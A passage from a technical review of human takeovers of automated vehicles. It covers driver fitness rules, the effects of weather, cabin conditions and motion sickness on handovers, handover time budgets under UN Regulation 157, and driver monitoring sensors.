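The same approach works for a Level 3 car. British rules allow people to drive a car if their risk of a seizure is no more than 20% a year, which is about 23 per million hours. Suppose a seizure leaves the user unable to drive for 30 minutes and the car requests a takeover every two hours on average. The chance that a request falls in those 30 minutes is about one in four, so seizures would cause about 5.7 unanswered requests per million hours. If 100,000 people at this limit each used the system for 200 hours a year, there would be about 114 unanswered requests annually. All of these would put the car in danger if it couldn't stop by itself, but only about one a year would if the cars stopped safely in 99% of cases.

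### Fitness rules for users and remote operators

Fitness rules mostly depend on whether someone is legally a driver. In Britain, a person using Level 2 automation is a driver like any other. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, creates the status of "user-in-charge" for someone at the controls of an authorised car that is driving itself. Users-in-charge are not liable for how the car drives, but they must remain fit to take over. The Highway Code already applies the drink-drive limit to people using self-driving cars.

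EU law sets minimum medical standards for driving licences but leaves most traffic law to member states. Drivers with epilepsy must normally go a year without a seizure to drive a car, and ten years without seizures or epilepsy medication to drive a lorry or bus. Britain has similar standards. The EU revised its licence rules in 2025 to require a medical check when drivers obtain or renew a licence, although countries may let car drivers assess themselves instead. Self-assessment is a weak test for conditions that people don't notice or don't want to report. Under German law, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still the driver and so must meet the ordinary fitness rules.

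In the US, states set the medical rules for private drivers, and many apply drink-driving laws to anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, which can include a person who isn't steering. Federal rules for interstate lorry and bus drivers are stricter, and they set an alcohol limit of 0.04% and exclude people with epilepsy unless they obtain an exemption. Some states treat a fully automated system as the vehicle's operator, and Florida doesn't require a licensed person on board.

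Remote drivers generally need a driving licence. Germany's remote-driving ordinance, in force since December 2025, treats them as drivers, and California has required remote operators in its driverless tests to hold the right class of licence for the vehicle. A car licence is weak evidence of fitness for this job, since someone with a 20% annual risk of a seizure can hold one. British law, EU-wide law and US federal law appear to have no medical standard specifically for remote assistants, so employers have to set their own.

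Aviation regulators already match the medical standard to the job. New Zealand CAA's *Medical Incapacitation* gives the example of a person with entirely normal heart tests six months after a small heart attack, who may qualify for a class 2 medical certificate, the kind private pilots hold, but not for work as the only pilot on passenger flights. An employer of remote operators can apply the same reasoning by working out what would happen in the minute after an operator collapsed. Someone who remotely drives a lorry at 80 km/h should meet at least the standard for lorry drivers, and the lorry should stop if the operator stops responding. Someone with well-controlled epilepsy could safely advise stationary vehicles, provided that unanswered calls go to a colleague.

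## Light, weather, heat, noise and motion

A driver who is healthy, sober and rested may still take over badly from the automation in fog, in glare or after an hour of reading on a winding road. Employers can't select people who are immune to these conditions, so designers have to allow for the effects. The evidence on how such conditions affect takeovers is reasonable for fog but limited for almost all the others.

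| Condition | Main effect on the person | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness and glare | Hazards are harder to see | Manual driving |
| Fog, snow and rain | Hazards appear later | Takeover experiments in simulators |
| Heat and cold | Fatigue, discomfort, stiff hands | Manual driving, and one takeover experiment at mild temperatures |
| Stale air | Possibly fatigue | The same takeover experiment, offices and manual driving |
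| Noise | Alarms and speech are harder to hear | Laboratory tasks |
| Vibration | Drowsiness, less precise control | Manual driving in simulators |
| Motion sickness | Nausea, drowsiness, distraction | Passengers and ships, with little on takeovers |

### Darkness and glare

Dipped headlights may not reveal a dark, unlit object until it is about 50 metres ahead, which a car at 110 km/h covers in 1.6 seconds. Eyes also take minutes to adapt to darkness, so someone who looks up from a bright screen sees less than someone who has been watching the road. Glare also makes it harder to see because light scatters inside the eye and washes out faint objects.

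In manual driving, lighting can have a very large effect on whether drivers notice pedestrians. Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry (2005) asked drivers on a closed road to say when they recognised a pedestrian. With dipped headlights and glare, drivers recognised only 5% of pedestrians dressed in black. Without glare, they recognised every pedestrian who wore reflective strips that showed the movement of the limbs. Redelmeier and Raza (2017) found from Canadian hospital records that the risk of a life-threatening crash was 16% higher in bright sunlight than in ordinary weather. That figure covers bright sunlight in general, and the risk may well be higher when low sun is in the driver's eyes.

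*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* suggests only that darkness may lengthen takeover time because drivers need time and effort to adapt. Measuring this effect requires care because testing people at night also changes how sleepy they are.

### Fog, snow and rain

*Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) reports the most informative weather experiment. It used the same 76 younger and older drivers as their experiment on age and reading. Each person did four short simulated drives, one each in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, in random order. About half drove on a city road at 30 mph and the rest on a motorway at 60 mph. As before, they read aloud until the car signalled them to take over, 20 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle in its lane. The table combines figures from the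 paper and Li's thesis.

| Average result | Clear | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility (metres) | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| First steering or pedal input, younger drivers (seconds) | 3.09 | 3.34 | 3.76 | 4.24 |
| First steering or pedal input, older drivers (seconds) | 4.46 | 4.32 | 4.16 | 4.36 |
| Indicator on for the lane change (seconds) | 8.79 | 10.84 | 16.27 | 18.77 |
| Time to collision on leaving the lane (seconds) | 9.38 | 7.30 | 4.47 | 2.81 |
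| Takeovers with a collision or near miss (out of 76) | 1 | 1 | 23 | 50 |

Weather had no significant overall effect on takeover time (p = 0.131), yet two-thirds of the takeovers in fog ended in a collision or near miss. Drivers could hear the takeover request equally well in any weather, so they took the wheel about equally quickly, but they then had to find the obstacle. On the motorway, it was 536 metres away when the request sounded, and fog hid it until it was 100 metres away. A driver who kept to 60 mph therefore had 3.7 seconds to respond after the obstacle became visible, instead of 20. On the city road, the driver had 7.5 seconds.

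The age groups also differed in a way the overall average does not show. Younger drivers took 1.15 seconds longer to make their first input in fog than in clear weather (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.00), while older drivers' times hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that older drivers kept up their speed of response at the expense of accuracy. In snow, 17 of the 39 older drivers had a collision or near miss, compared with 6 of the 37 younger ones. In fog, where the obstacle appeared so late, younger drivers had little advantage, with 24 having a collision or near miss compared with 26 older drivers.

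Takeover times also varied more in bad weather, with a standard deviation of 1.47 seconds in clear conditions and 2.26 seconds in fog. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 6.7 seconds in clear weather and 8.8 in fog. Other drivers rushed, steering or pressing a pedal before their eyes, hands and feet were all in position. Li counted 3 such takeovers in clear weather and 15 each in snow and fog. Only 21 of the 76 drivers braked in fog, and the others just steered.

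The 50 incidents in fog include collisions, leaving the road, and any lane change completed with less than 1.5 seconds to collision, which at 30 mph means passing within about 20 metres, so they are not a crash rate. The car also drove as fast in fog as in sunshine, which a well-designed system shouldn't do. On the other hand, the simulator had no slippery roads, so the experiment probably understates the danger of snow. A car that can brake at 3 m/s² on packed snow needs 120 metres to stop from 60 mph, about twice as far as on a dry road. The experiment's clear-weather results are nearly identical to those for reading in the earlier experiment and seem to come from the same drives, so they don't independently confirm the age gap.

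In another simulator experiment, Peng, Chen and Chen (2022) found that fog that reduced visibility from over 1,000 metres to 140 metres had no significant effect on takeover time, the driver's choice of response or the risk of a collision (*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*). Thirty people watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h, two to four seconds behind. When the takeover request came, the car in front either held its speed or braked. It was never more than about 90 metres ahead at that point, so drivers could see it and its brake lights throughout.

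These results are compatible because fog matters when it hides the hazard. A designer can check for this by dividing visibility by speed. If the result is shorter than the time budget, the driver won't be able to see the hazard during the first part of the handover. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the car had detected an obstacle that the driver couldn't see, but its message didn't mention it. Telling the driver that a stationary car was blocking the lane 500 metres ahead would probably have helped more than a louder alarm.

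### Heat, cold and stale air

Heat makes people tired and uncomfortable, while cold stiffens their hands and distracts them. Carbon dioxide builds up when the ventilation recirculates the cabin air. *The Influence of Cabin Environment on Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements showing that it reaches about 2,500 parts per million within minutes in cars with several occupants. In buildings, people seem to think less clearly above roughly 2,000 parts per million.

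Wang and colleagues had 60 drivers spend 90 minutes in a simulator enclosed in plastic film. Six groups of ten each experienced a different combination of temperature (22.5, 25 or 27.5 °C) and carbon dioxide level (about 1,200 or 4,200 parts per million). Participants watched a documentary and had to take over five times. Drivers at 27.5 °C made their first steering or braking input 0.35 seconds sooner than those at 25 °C and kept closer to the centre of the lane. Drivers at 22.5 °C looked at the road 0.26 seconds sooner than those at 25 °C but didn't take over significantly faster. High carbon dioxide had no significant effect on takeover time, although drivers then held their speed less steadily.

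For comparison, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of takeover research, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases. The benefit of a warm cabin would be about an eighth of that, and it may not be real. Each person experienced only one temperature, so the comparison depends on 60 people, but the statistical tests seem to treat most of the 236 takeovers as separate evidence. This makes chance differences between small groups look more convincing than they are. Wang and colleagues also adjusted for each driver's first takeover, which came after 15 minutes in the test conditions.

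The finding about warmth also conflicts with an older experiment on manual driving. Wyon and colleagues (1996) had people drive in real traffic for an hour at 21 or 27 °C and respond to occasional signals in the car. At 27 °C, drivers missed 50% more signals and took 22% longer to respond. An alarm may explain the difference, as with fatigue, because warmth could make people miss small signals without slowing their response to a loud takeover request. If so, a warm cabin is a bigger problem at Level 2 than at Level 3.

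The evidence on extreme temperatures comes from manual driving. In experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, drivers drifted more in their lane in a cabin at 5 or 35 °C than at 20 °C, and made more large steering corrections on a 600-kilometre drive at 32 °C. Cooling the face briefly made drivers on monotonous roads less sleepy.

Similar caution applies to the carbon dioxide result. The gas in the high-concentration groups came from a cylinder, whereas stale air also contains body odours and moisture. A level of 4,200 parts per million is also more typical of a full car with recirculation on than of a car carrying one commuter. Opening the fresh-air vent uses little extra energy in mild weather, so it is a sensible precaution even on weak evidence. In very hot or cold weather it uses more, which shortens an electric car's range.

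### Noise and vibration

Noise can drown out an alarm or make a spoken request hard to understand. The international standard for auditory danger signals, ISO 7731, recommends a signal at least 15 decibels louder than its surroundings. In a car cabin at 70 decibels on the motorway, the alarm would therefore have to reach about 85. A film soundtrack raises the required level further, and headphones can make the alarm inaudible unless the car can mute them.

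Noise can also make it harder to think. Szalma and Hancock (2011) combined 797 results from 242 studies and found that the size of the effect depended heavily on the task, the type of noise and whether the noise was continuous or intermittent. Few of the tasks studied resemble a takeover. Steady motorway noise could plausibly make a bored driver sleepier, while nearby conversations could distract a remote assistant trying to follow a call.

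Vibration can make people drowsy. In a simulator experiment by Neng Zhang and colleagues (2018), 15 people drove a monotonous highway twice, once with the seat vibrating at 4 to 7 cycles per second and once with it still. With vibration, changes in their heartbeat indicated drowsiness within 15 to 30 minutes. Azizan and colleagues (2017) exposed 20 men to half an hour of random vibration at 1 to 15 cycles per second. Afterwards, the men felt sleepier, steered less steadily and drifted more in their lane. Stronger vibration also blurs small text and makes it harder to press the right button on a touchscreen.

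Both vibration experiments were small and involved manual driving. Vibration may affect people supervising automation more, because supervising makes people sleepier than driving does, but this is a guess. Wang and colleagues looked for earlier takeover experiments on any aspect of the cabin environment and found only one, on the smell of peppermint.

### Motion sickness

People usually become motion sick when the inner ear senses movement that the eyes don't see or that the brain didn't expect. Drivers rarely get sick because they can anticipate every bend. A Level 3 user is effectively a passenger until the takeover request, and reading makes the sickness worse because the page stays still while the car turns. Slow movements that repeat about once every five seconds, such as the rolling of a ship or the surge of stop-start traffic, cause the most nausea.

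For ships, the international standard ISO 2631-1 gives a rough estimate of the percentage of people who will vomit:

V = a × √t ÷ 3

Here a is the average strength of the vertical movement in m/s², weighted towards the slow movements that cause sickness, and t is the exposure in seconds. At 0.5 m/s², V is about 14% after two hours and 20% after four. The formula applies to adults who aren't used to the motion, so experienced crews should do better. But people work less well long before they vomit, so the formula can't be used to work out how many are fit to keep watch. It is also unreliable for cars, where most of the motion is horizontal.

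Sivak and Schoettle (2015) estimated that 6% to 10% of American adults would often, usually or always feel some motion sickness in a fully self-driving car. They based this forecast on a survey of what people said they would do during the journey. The figure could be higher if a feature of the car encouraged everyone to watch films.

Few experiments have measured how well people take over while they feel sick. Slower or clumsier takeovers seem likely, because nausea takes up attention and motion sickness can make people drowsy even without nausea. Simulator experiments are poorly suited to testing this because they tend to lose the people who feel ill. Peng, Chen and Chen recruited 35 people and excluded five who couldn't finish because of simulator sickness. Simulator sickness also has a different cause from sickness in a moving vehicle, since people in a fixed simulator see movement that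 they don't feel. A proper test needs a moving vehicle and results for everyone who felt sick, including those who gave up.

The simplest remedies are to drive smoothly and to mount the screen high enough for the user to see the road around it. Tasks that involve listening or talking are better still and can also help with passive fatigue. Medicine is riskier because dimenhydrinate, a common travel sickness tablet, contains diphenhydramine, the sedating antihistamine that impaired drivers in the hay fever trial.

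### When the same conditions affect the machine and the person

Fog scatters the light from a car's laser sensors, low sun can blind its cameras and snow can cover lane markings. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* points out that weather can weaken a system's ability to recognise its surroundings and so trigger a takeover. Fog that triggers a takeover also makes it harder for the driver to see. Engineers call a single event that disables both a system and its backup a common-cause failure.

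The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how this can happen in aviation. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had to fly by hand at night, among storm clouds over the Atlantic, with unreliable speed readings and no visible horizon. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died.

An invented example shows why a safety calculation can miss the problem. Suppose that in clear weather a car makes 0.1 takeover requests an hour and drivers answer 1% of them too late. In fog, which accounts for 5% of driving hours, the car makes 2 requests an hour and drivers answer 5% of them too late.

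An analyst might estimate the rate of late responses by multiplying two averages. The average request rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195 an hour. The average share of late responses across driving hours is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%. Their product is about 0.0023 late responses an hour, or one every 427 hours.

The correct method is to multiply within each type of weather first and then add:

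0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.00095 + 0.005 = 0.00595

That is about 0.0060 late responses an hour, or one every 168 hours, so the first method misses more than half of the problem. Fog makes up 5% of the hours but produces 84% of the late responses. The missing amount is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in request rate) × (difference in late share)

where p is the share of hours with fog. In the example this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.9 × 0.04 = 0.0036. It would be zero if fog affected only the car or only the driver. The analyst could also get the right answer by averaging the late share over requests instead of hours, since just over half of all requests come in fog. That requires records of the weather at each request.

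### Choosing what to control

The same invented figures can be used to compare remedies. The assumptions about how well each one works are also invented.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Late responses per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.0 |
| Better cabin conditions | A tenth fewer late responses in all weather | 5.4 |
| Earlier warning in fog | Late share in fog falls from 5% to 2.5% | 3.5 |
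| No automation in fog | One handover as each two-hour spell of fog begins, 1% answered late | 1.2 |

Restricting the operating conditions has the largest effect here because it removes the dangerous combination. But the person then has to drive through the fog by hand, and the table leaves out any crashes that follow. The car must also detect or forecast the fog early enough to hand over while the driver can still see. If it reacts only once inside the fog, the restriction creates the takeover it was meant to prevent. Driving more slowly is a partial alternative, since halving the speed doubles the time between seeing an obstacle and reaching it.

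Li and colleagues recommend warning drivers about bad weather while they are still doing something else, so they can prepare for a possible takeover. They also suggest projecting the driving environment onto a head-up display to make up for poor visibility. Their experiment didn't test either idea. A weather warning does little harm if fog is rare, but drivers will learn to ignore the warnings if the car gives one for every shower.

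Cabin conditions matter less in this example, but improving them is easy and helps in all weather. Indoor conditions matter more in a control room, where an employer can set the temperature, lighting and noise for everyone and operators don't feel the vehicle's motion. Fog still affects the cameras operators rely on and can make many vehicles send requests for help at once.

Replacing the invented figures with real ones requires tests under the worst combination of conditions that actually occurs, such as fog before dawn with a user who has been reading in a warm car with the air on recirculation. Testing fog, darkness and fatigue on separate days could miss how each worsens the others.

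## Setting the time allowed for a handover

A Level 3 car should ask the driver to take over before it reaches its limits, and its designer has to decide how much time to allow. Experiments have tested times from 2 to 60 seconds. The right figure depends on what the driver should have achieved by then, since touching the wheel, steering, understanding the traffic and returning to normal driving take very different lengths of time.

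### From the request to settled steering

The times in this table are averages for drivers who were awake and sitting in a simulator or laboratory.

| Step | How researchers detect it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes, hands and feet in position | Video or sensors | 1 to 3 seconds |
| First deliberate input | Wheel turned more than 2 degrees, or brake pedal pressed more than 10% | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Knowing where nearby cars are | Drivers reconstruct the scene from memory | 7 to 12 seconds |
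| Judging how fast those cars are moving | The same test, with speeds | 20 seconds or more |
| Settled steering | Steering corrections and lane position | 35 to 40 seconds |

The first two rows come from the experiment on age and reading. Getting into position is largely a reflex, and two studies cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* found that it took about the same time in different scenarios. Researchers usually measure takeover time until the driver's first deliberate input, but some measure only until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. For older drivers who had been reading, this would shorten the measured time by about a second and a half.

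Most drivers act before they fully understand the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan. Placement accuracy stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants had nothing else to do, so a driver who also has to put down a tablet and steer may need longer.

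Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 simulated takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds to avoid a crash scene ahead. Better situation awareness went with faster responses, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what drivers can manage and what the situation demands. Each driver took over nine times, each time after no more than a minute of automated driving, so the results may not apply to someone who has been reading for an hour.

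Steering takes the longest to settle after a handover. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. No practical time budget for an unexpected event is that long, so designers have to accept that drivers will take control before they are driving normally.

### What makes takeovers slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover time. It covers 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each is the average for a group of people in one condition, so individual times must have varied even more, though some later papers describe the data as 520 takeovers. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

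To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The table shows the average change in mean takeover time.

| Comparison | Change (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Task on a handheld device instead of hands-free | +1.33 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 |
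| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 |

The last two rows are less certain because they are based on five studies or fewer.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. They use the extra time to check mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a low average takeover time shouldn't necessarily be a design target.

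Handheld devices slow takeovers because people have to move their arms from the task to the controls. In other work by Zhang's group, this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. The group recommends banning handheld tasks wherever takeovers can be urgent.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that estimates takeover time from several factors at once. For an urgent takeover with an audible request, after a hands-free visual task and with no traffic to consider, the estimate is 2.15 seconds. A handheld device raises this to 2.71 seconds. Because the model multiplies effects, a handheld device, nearby traffic and no urgency would together raise the estimate to about 5.2 seconds.

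Many published average takeover times are probably too low for private motorists, because participants get faster with practice. Most of the studies (92 of 129) tested the same people in more than one condition, whereas someone who has just bought a Level 3 car may get their first takeover request weeks later, without having practised. Adding a second to a published average is a crude correction, but it is better than assuming that a new owner will respond as quickly as a practised participant.

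The effect of traffic on takeover time is disputed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates higher traffic volumes with shorter takeover times, possibly because experiments with heavy traffic also tend to involve more urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared different studies, in which takeovers appeared faster in situations that needed more complicated responses. For traffic, the comparisons within experiments are more convincing.

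Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* calculates a much lower average, 1.14 seconds, from records of 1,143 takeovers in Californian road tests. But those were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would respond.

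### Suggested budgets and the takeover buffer

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review of 100 papers by Liang and colleagues, lists 11 experiments that led to suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so the range partly reflects which budgets they chose to test. For example, an experiment that compares only 4 and 7 seconds can show that 7 is better, but not whether it is enough.

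Seven seconds became the most common time allowed for a handover after Gold and colleagues compared it with five seconds in 2013, though they noted that drivers given that long had low situation awareness. Studies also judge the time allowed by different standards. Wan and Wu tested times of up to 60 seconds and settled on 10 as both safe and efficient, while older people in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15.

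The review proposes a simple rule:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to brake or change lanes after the first deliberate input. Researchers can calculate it by subtraction after a takeover, but a designer has to choose it in advance.

Drivers given more time for a handover use part of it before they act, so adding two seconds to the time budget adds less than two seconds to the buffer, the time left for the manoeuvre. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average when they had five seconds and in 2.89 seconds when they had seven. They therefore used about 0.8 of the extra two seconds before acting, and the average buffer grew by about 1.2 seconds, from 2.90 to 4.11.

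Across the ten experiments in the review that reported takeover times, the buffer averaged 6.0 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. The review suggests that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This ratio is weak evidence because it, too, is affected by researchers recommending the longest buffer they tested. An experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) is a better guide. It compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions at or below the researchers' acceptable rate. This is only one study, and a different road or a stricter collision limit could require a longer buffer.

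### Why the average takeover time is a poor basis

The review gives takeover times for drivers who were reading when the request came. The mean was 3.61 seconds for younger drivers (standard deviation 1.79) and 4.33 seconds for older ones (standard deviation 1.84). These figures are averages across the four conditions of the weather experiment, from clear air to fog.

A log-normal curve allows for the long tail of slow responses. It assumes that the logarithm of takeover time follows the familiar bell curve. For a mean m and standard deviation s, its parameters are

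σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

μ = ln m − σ²/2

and the share of drivers slower than T seconds is

1 − Φ((ln T − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For younger readers, σ is 0.47 and μ is 1.17. With T = 10, the value in the outer brackets is (2.30 − 1.17)/0.47 = 2.4, and about 0.8% of drivers are slower than that.

The next table gives the share of readers who would make no input within the time allowed, and the share who would have less than four seconds left for the manoeuvre.

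| Time budget | No input in time, younger | No input in time, older | Under 4 seconds left, younger | Under 4 seconds left, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 5% | 8% | 56% | 76% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 1.2% | 9% | 16% |
| 12 seconds | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3% | 4% |
| 15 seconds | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

People take about four seconds on average to touch the controls, and nearly everyone would do so within a ten-second budget. But about one in six older readers would then have less than four seconds left to act. A designer who added four seconds to the older group's mean would set the budget at 8.3 seconds, which would leave about 42% of that group with less than four seconds to act.

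Some of these figures depend heavily on the assumed curve. With an ordinary bell curve, the share of younger readers slower than 10 seconds would be about 1 in 5,600 instead of 1 in 125. The two curves nearly agree at six seconds, with about 9% of younger readers slower than that under either curve. The ten-second results with a four-second buffer are therefore fairly robust, but the smallest percentages in the table are little more than guesses. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve fitted their data better than a bell curve, but their data were group averages rather than individual drivers' times.

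The readers also had 20 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. With only seven seconds, they would probably have hurried, so the table's top row is likely too pessimistic. But drivers who are short of time also tend to brake and steer harder.

Other errors make the table too optimistic. Participants had several takeovers in a short session and knew that requests were coming. Published averages also leave out people who never respond, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If one driver in 200 is asleep or can't hear the alarm, the failure rate with a 15-second budget is about 0.55% for younger drivers who are reading, instead of 0.05%. A few more seconds would hardly lower that rate, so the car needs a way to stop without the driver.

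### Fixed and adaptive budgets

A fixed budget gives every driver the same minimum time. It is easy to explain to drivers and for a regulator to check, but it has to be long enough for slow drivers in difficult situations, so most people will have more time than they need.

An adaptive time budget is the time a particular driver is predicted to need, plus a buffer. The prediction might use the driver's hand position and gaze, the surrounding traffic and past takeovers. The review describes hand and gaze signals as ready for use, although its table of predictors rates gaze as "emerging".

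Adaptive time budgets are possible only when the car detects well in advance that a handover will be needed. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, restricts them to planned, low-urgency handovers such as the end of a motorway zone or the approach to roadworks. If a car ahead suddenly brakes, there may be no extra time to give the driver, and the automation has to deal with the emergency itself.

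Supporters of adaptive budgets say that requests can also come too early. A driver who sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and go back to watching a film. The review suggests that takeover outcomes follow an upside-down U, improving as the budget grows and then gradually getting worse. It hasn't measured this curve, and the decline depends on counting comfort and efficiency as well as safety. Much of the evidence it cites shows only that performance stops improving beyond some point. The older people who preferred 45 seconds are another reason to doubt that longer budgets make outcomes worse.

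One way to reduce this harm without shortening the time budget is to tell the driver the reason for the request. "Motorway ends in 800 metres" makes sense on an empty road, but an unexplained alarm would be confusing there. A car that gives the reason can probably make its request earlier.

Prediction errors reduce the benefit of adapting. Suppose a car's predictions are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. If the car adds four seconds to each prediction, about half of drivers will be slower than predicted and have less than four seconds left. To leave at least four seconds for 95% of drivers, the car has to add about 2 more seconds (1.64 × 1.2).

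For the older readers, the average adaptive budget would then be 4.3 + 2.0 + 4 = 10.3 seconds. A fixed budget that worked as well for them would be about 11.8 seconds. Prediction therefore shortens the budget by 1.5 seconds on average, but by almost nothing with errors of 2 seconds.

Setting the time budget from a predicted takeover time is also circular, because drivers respond more quickly when they have less time. A model trained on drivers who had 20 seconds could therefore overestimate how long people need in an emergency, while one trained on hurried drivers could underestimate how long a careful takeover takes and lead the car to allow too little time for it.

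The safest compromise is a fixed minimum that the car can extend but never shorten. A driver with a laptop on their knees would get extra time before a known exit, while a driver who seemed alert would still get the minimum. If the prediction of how much time a driver needed were wrong, even the extended time might be too short, but no one would be worse off than with the fixed minimum alone.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

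UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. Mercedes-Benz also gives drivers of its cars 10 seconds to take over, according to Liang.

The ten-second rule has stayed the same while the speed limit for these systems has more than doubled. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. A car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) summarises a later amendment, which covered matters such as when the car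 may change lanes, but mentions no change to the transition time.

The regulation doesn't derive the 10-second figure from takeover experiments. The reasoning seems to be that 10 seconds doesn't have to be enough for every driver, because the car continues to drive during that time and stops if nobody takes over. The text published by MarkLines, an automotive information company, requires the system to "manage all situations including failures". An approved car should therefore normally be able to brake by itself for the crash scene seven seconds ahead that is common in experiments, so the percentages in the table above are not crash rates for such cars. Many of the slow drivers would instead be in a car braking to a halt, which carries other risks on a motorway.

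The 10-second period also has exceptions. After a severe failure, the car may start its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. If the car waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 520 metres to stop from 130 km/h. A driver who makes a first input at the tenth second is still 163 metres from the exit, or 4.5 seconds away at that speed. At 60 km/h this buffer is only 2.1 seconds, although a slower car is easier to stop.

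UN Regulation 185, adopted in June 2026, sets approval rules for automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It will cover some of the same vehicles as Regulation 157, and a separate proposal would amend Regulation 157 and several others to fit alongside it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A manufacturer planning a new Level 3 car should check which regulation will apply before designing around a 10-second handover.

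Under Regulation 157, the driver can override the system at any time, so a startled driver who wrenches the wheel two seconds into the ten allowed gives up the other eight. But taking hold of the wheel after a request switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. The benefit of allowing ten seconds therefore depends partly on how well the car can tell whether the driver is paying attention.

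## Monitoring the state of the person

A car needs evidence of its driver's state both when it is about to hand over control and when it relies on the driver to watch the road. A driver monitoring system infers that state from signs that usually accompany attention or wakefulness, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointing forwards.

The evidence a monitoring system needs depends on the person's job. Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car treats the driver as available if at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control, have appeared in the past 30 seconds. Someone engrossed in a film would count as available, which is acceptable at Level 3. A Level 2 car that checked only for these signs would not detect that the driver wasn't watching the road.

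### What each sensor can infer

| Sensor | Reasonable inference | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Something is pushing on the wheel | Whether it is a hand, and where the driver is looking |
| Head pose | Which way the face points | Glances made with the eyes alone |
| Gaze | Roughly which part of the car or road the eyes point at | Whether the driver has noticed anything there |
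| Eyelid closure | Advanced sleepiness | Early sleepiness, and distraction with open eyes |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | A change in arousal | What caused the change |

Torque sensors are cheap but easy to fool. A relaxed hand may apply too little force to register, while a knee or a weight hung on the steering wheel can apply enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives an example from an earlier Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected torque for 25 seconds, about 1% of that time.

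Cameras provide more direct information. Software locates the face, estimates the direction of the head and eyes, and assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen or the central screen. Some people look away by turning the head, like an owl, and others by moving mainly the eyes, like a lizard. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025) tests whether systems detect both movements, because a system that tracks only the head will miss many lizard glances.

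Gaze tracking is also fairly coarse. The camera system in the Ford cars described below has a maximum error of 4.1 degrees. This amounts to about 6.5 centimetres at the bottom of the windscreen, so the system can usually distinguish the road from the dashboard. But 50 metres ahead the error is 3.6 metres, the width of a lane, so the system can't tell whether the driver is looking at a stopped car or at the empty lane beside it.

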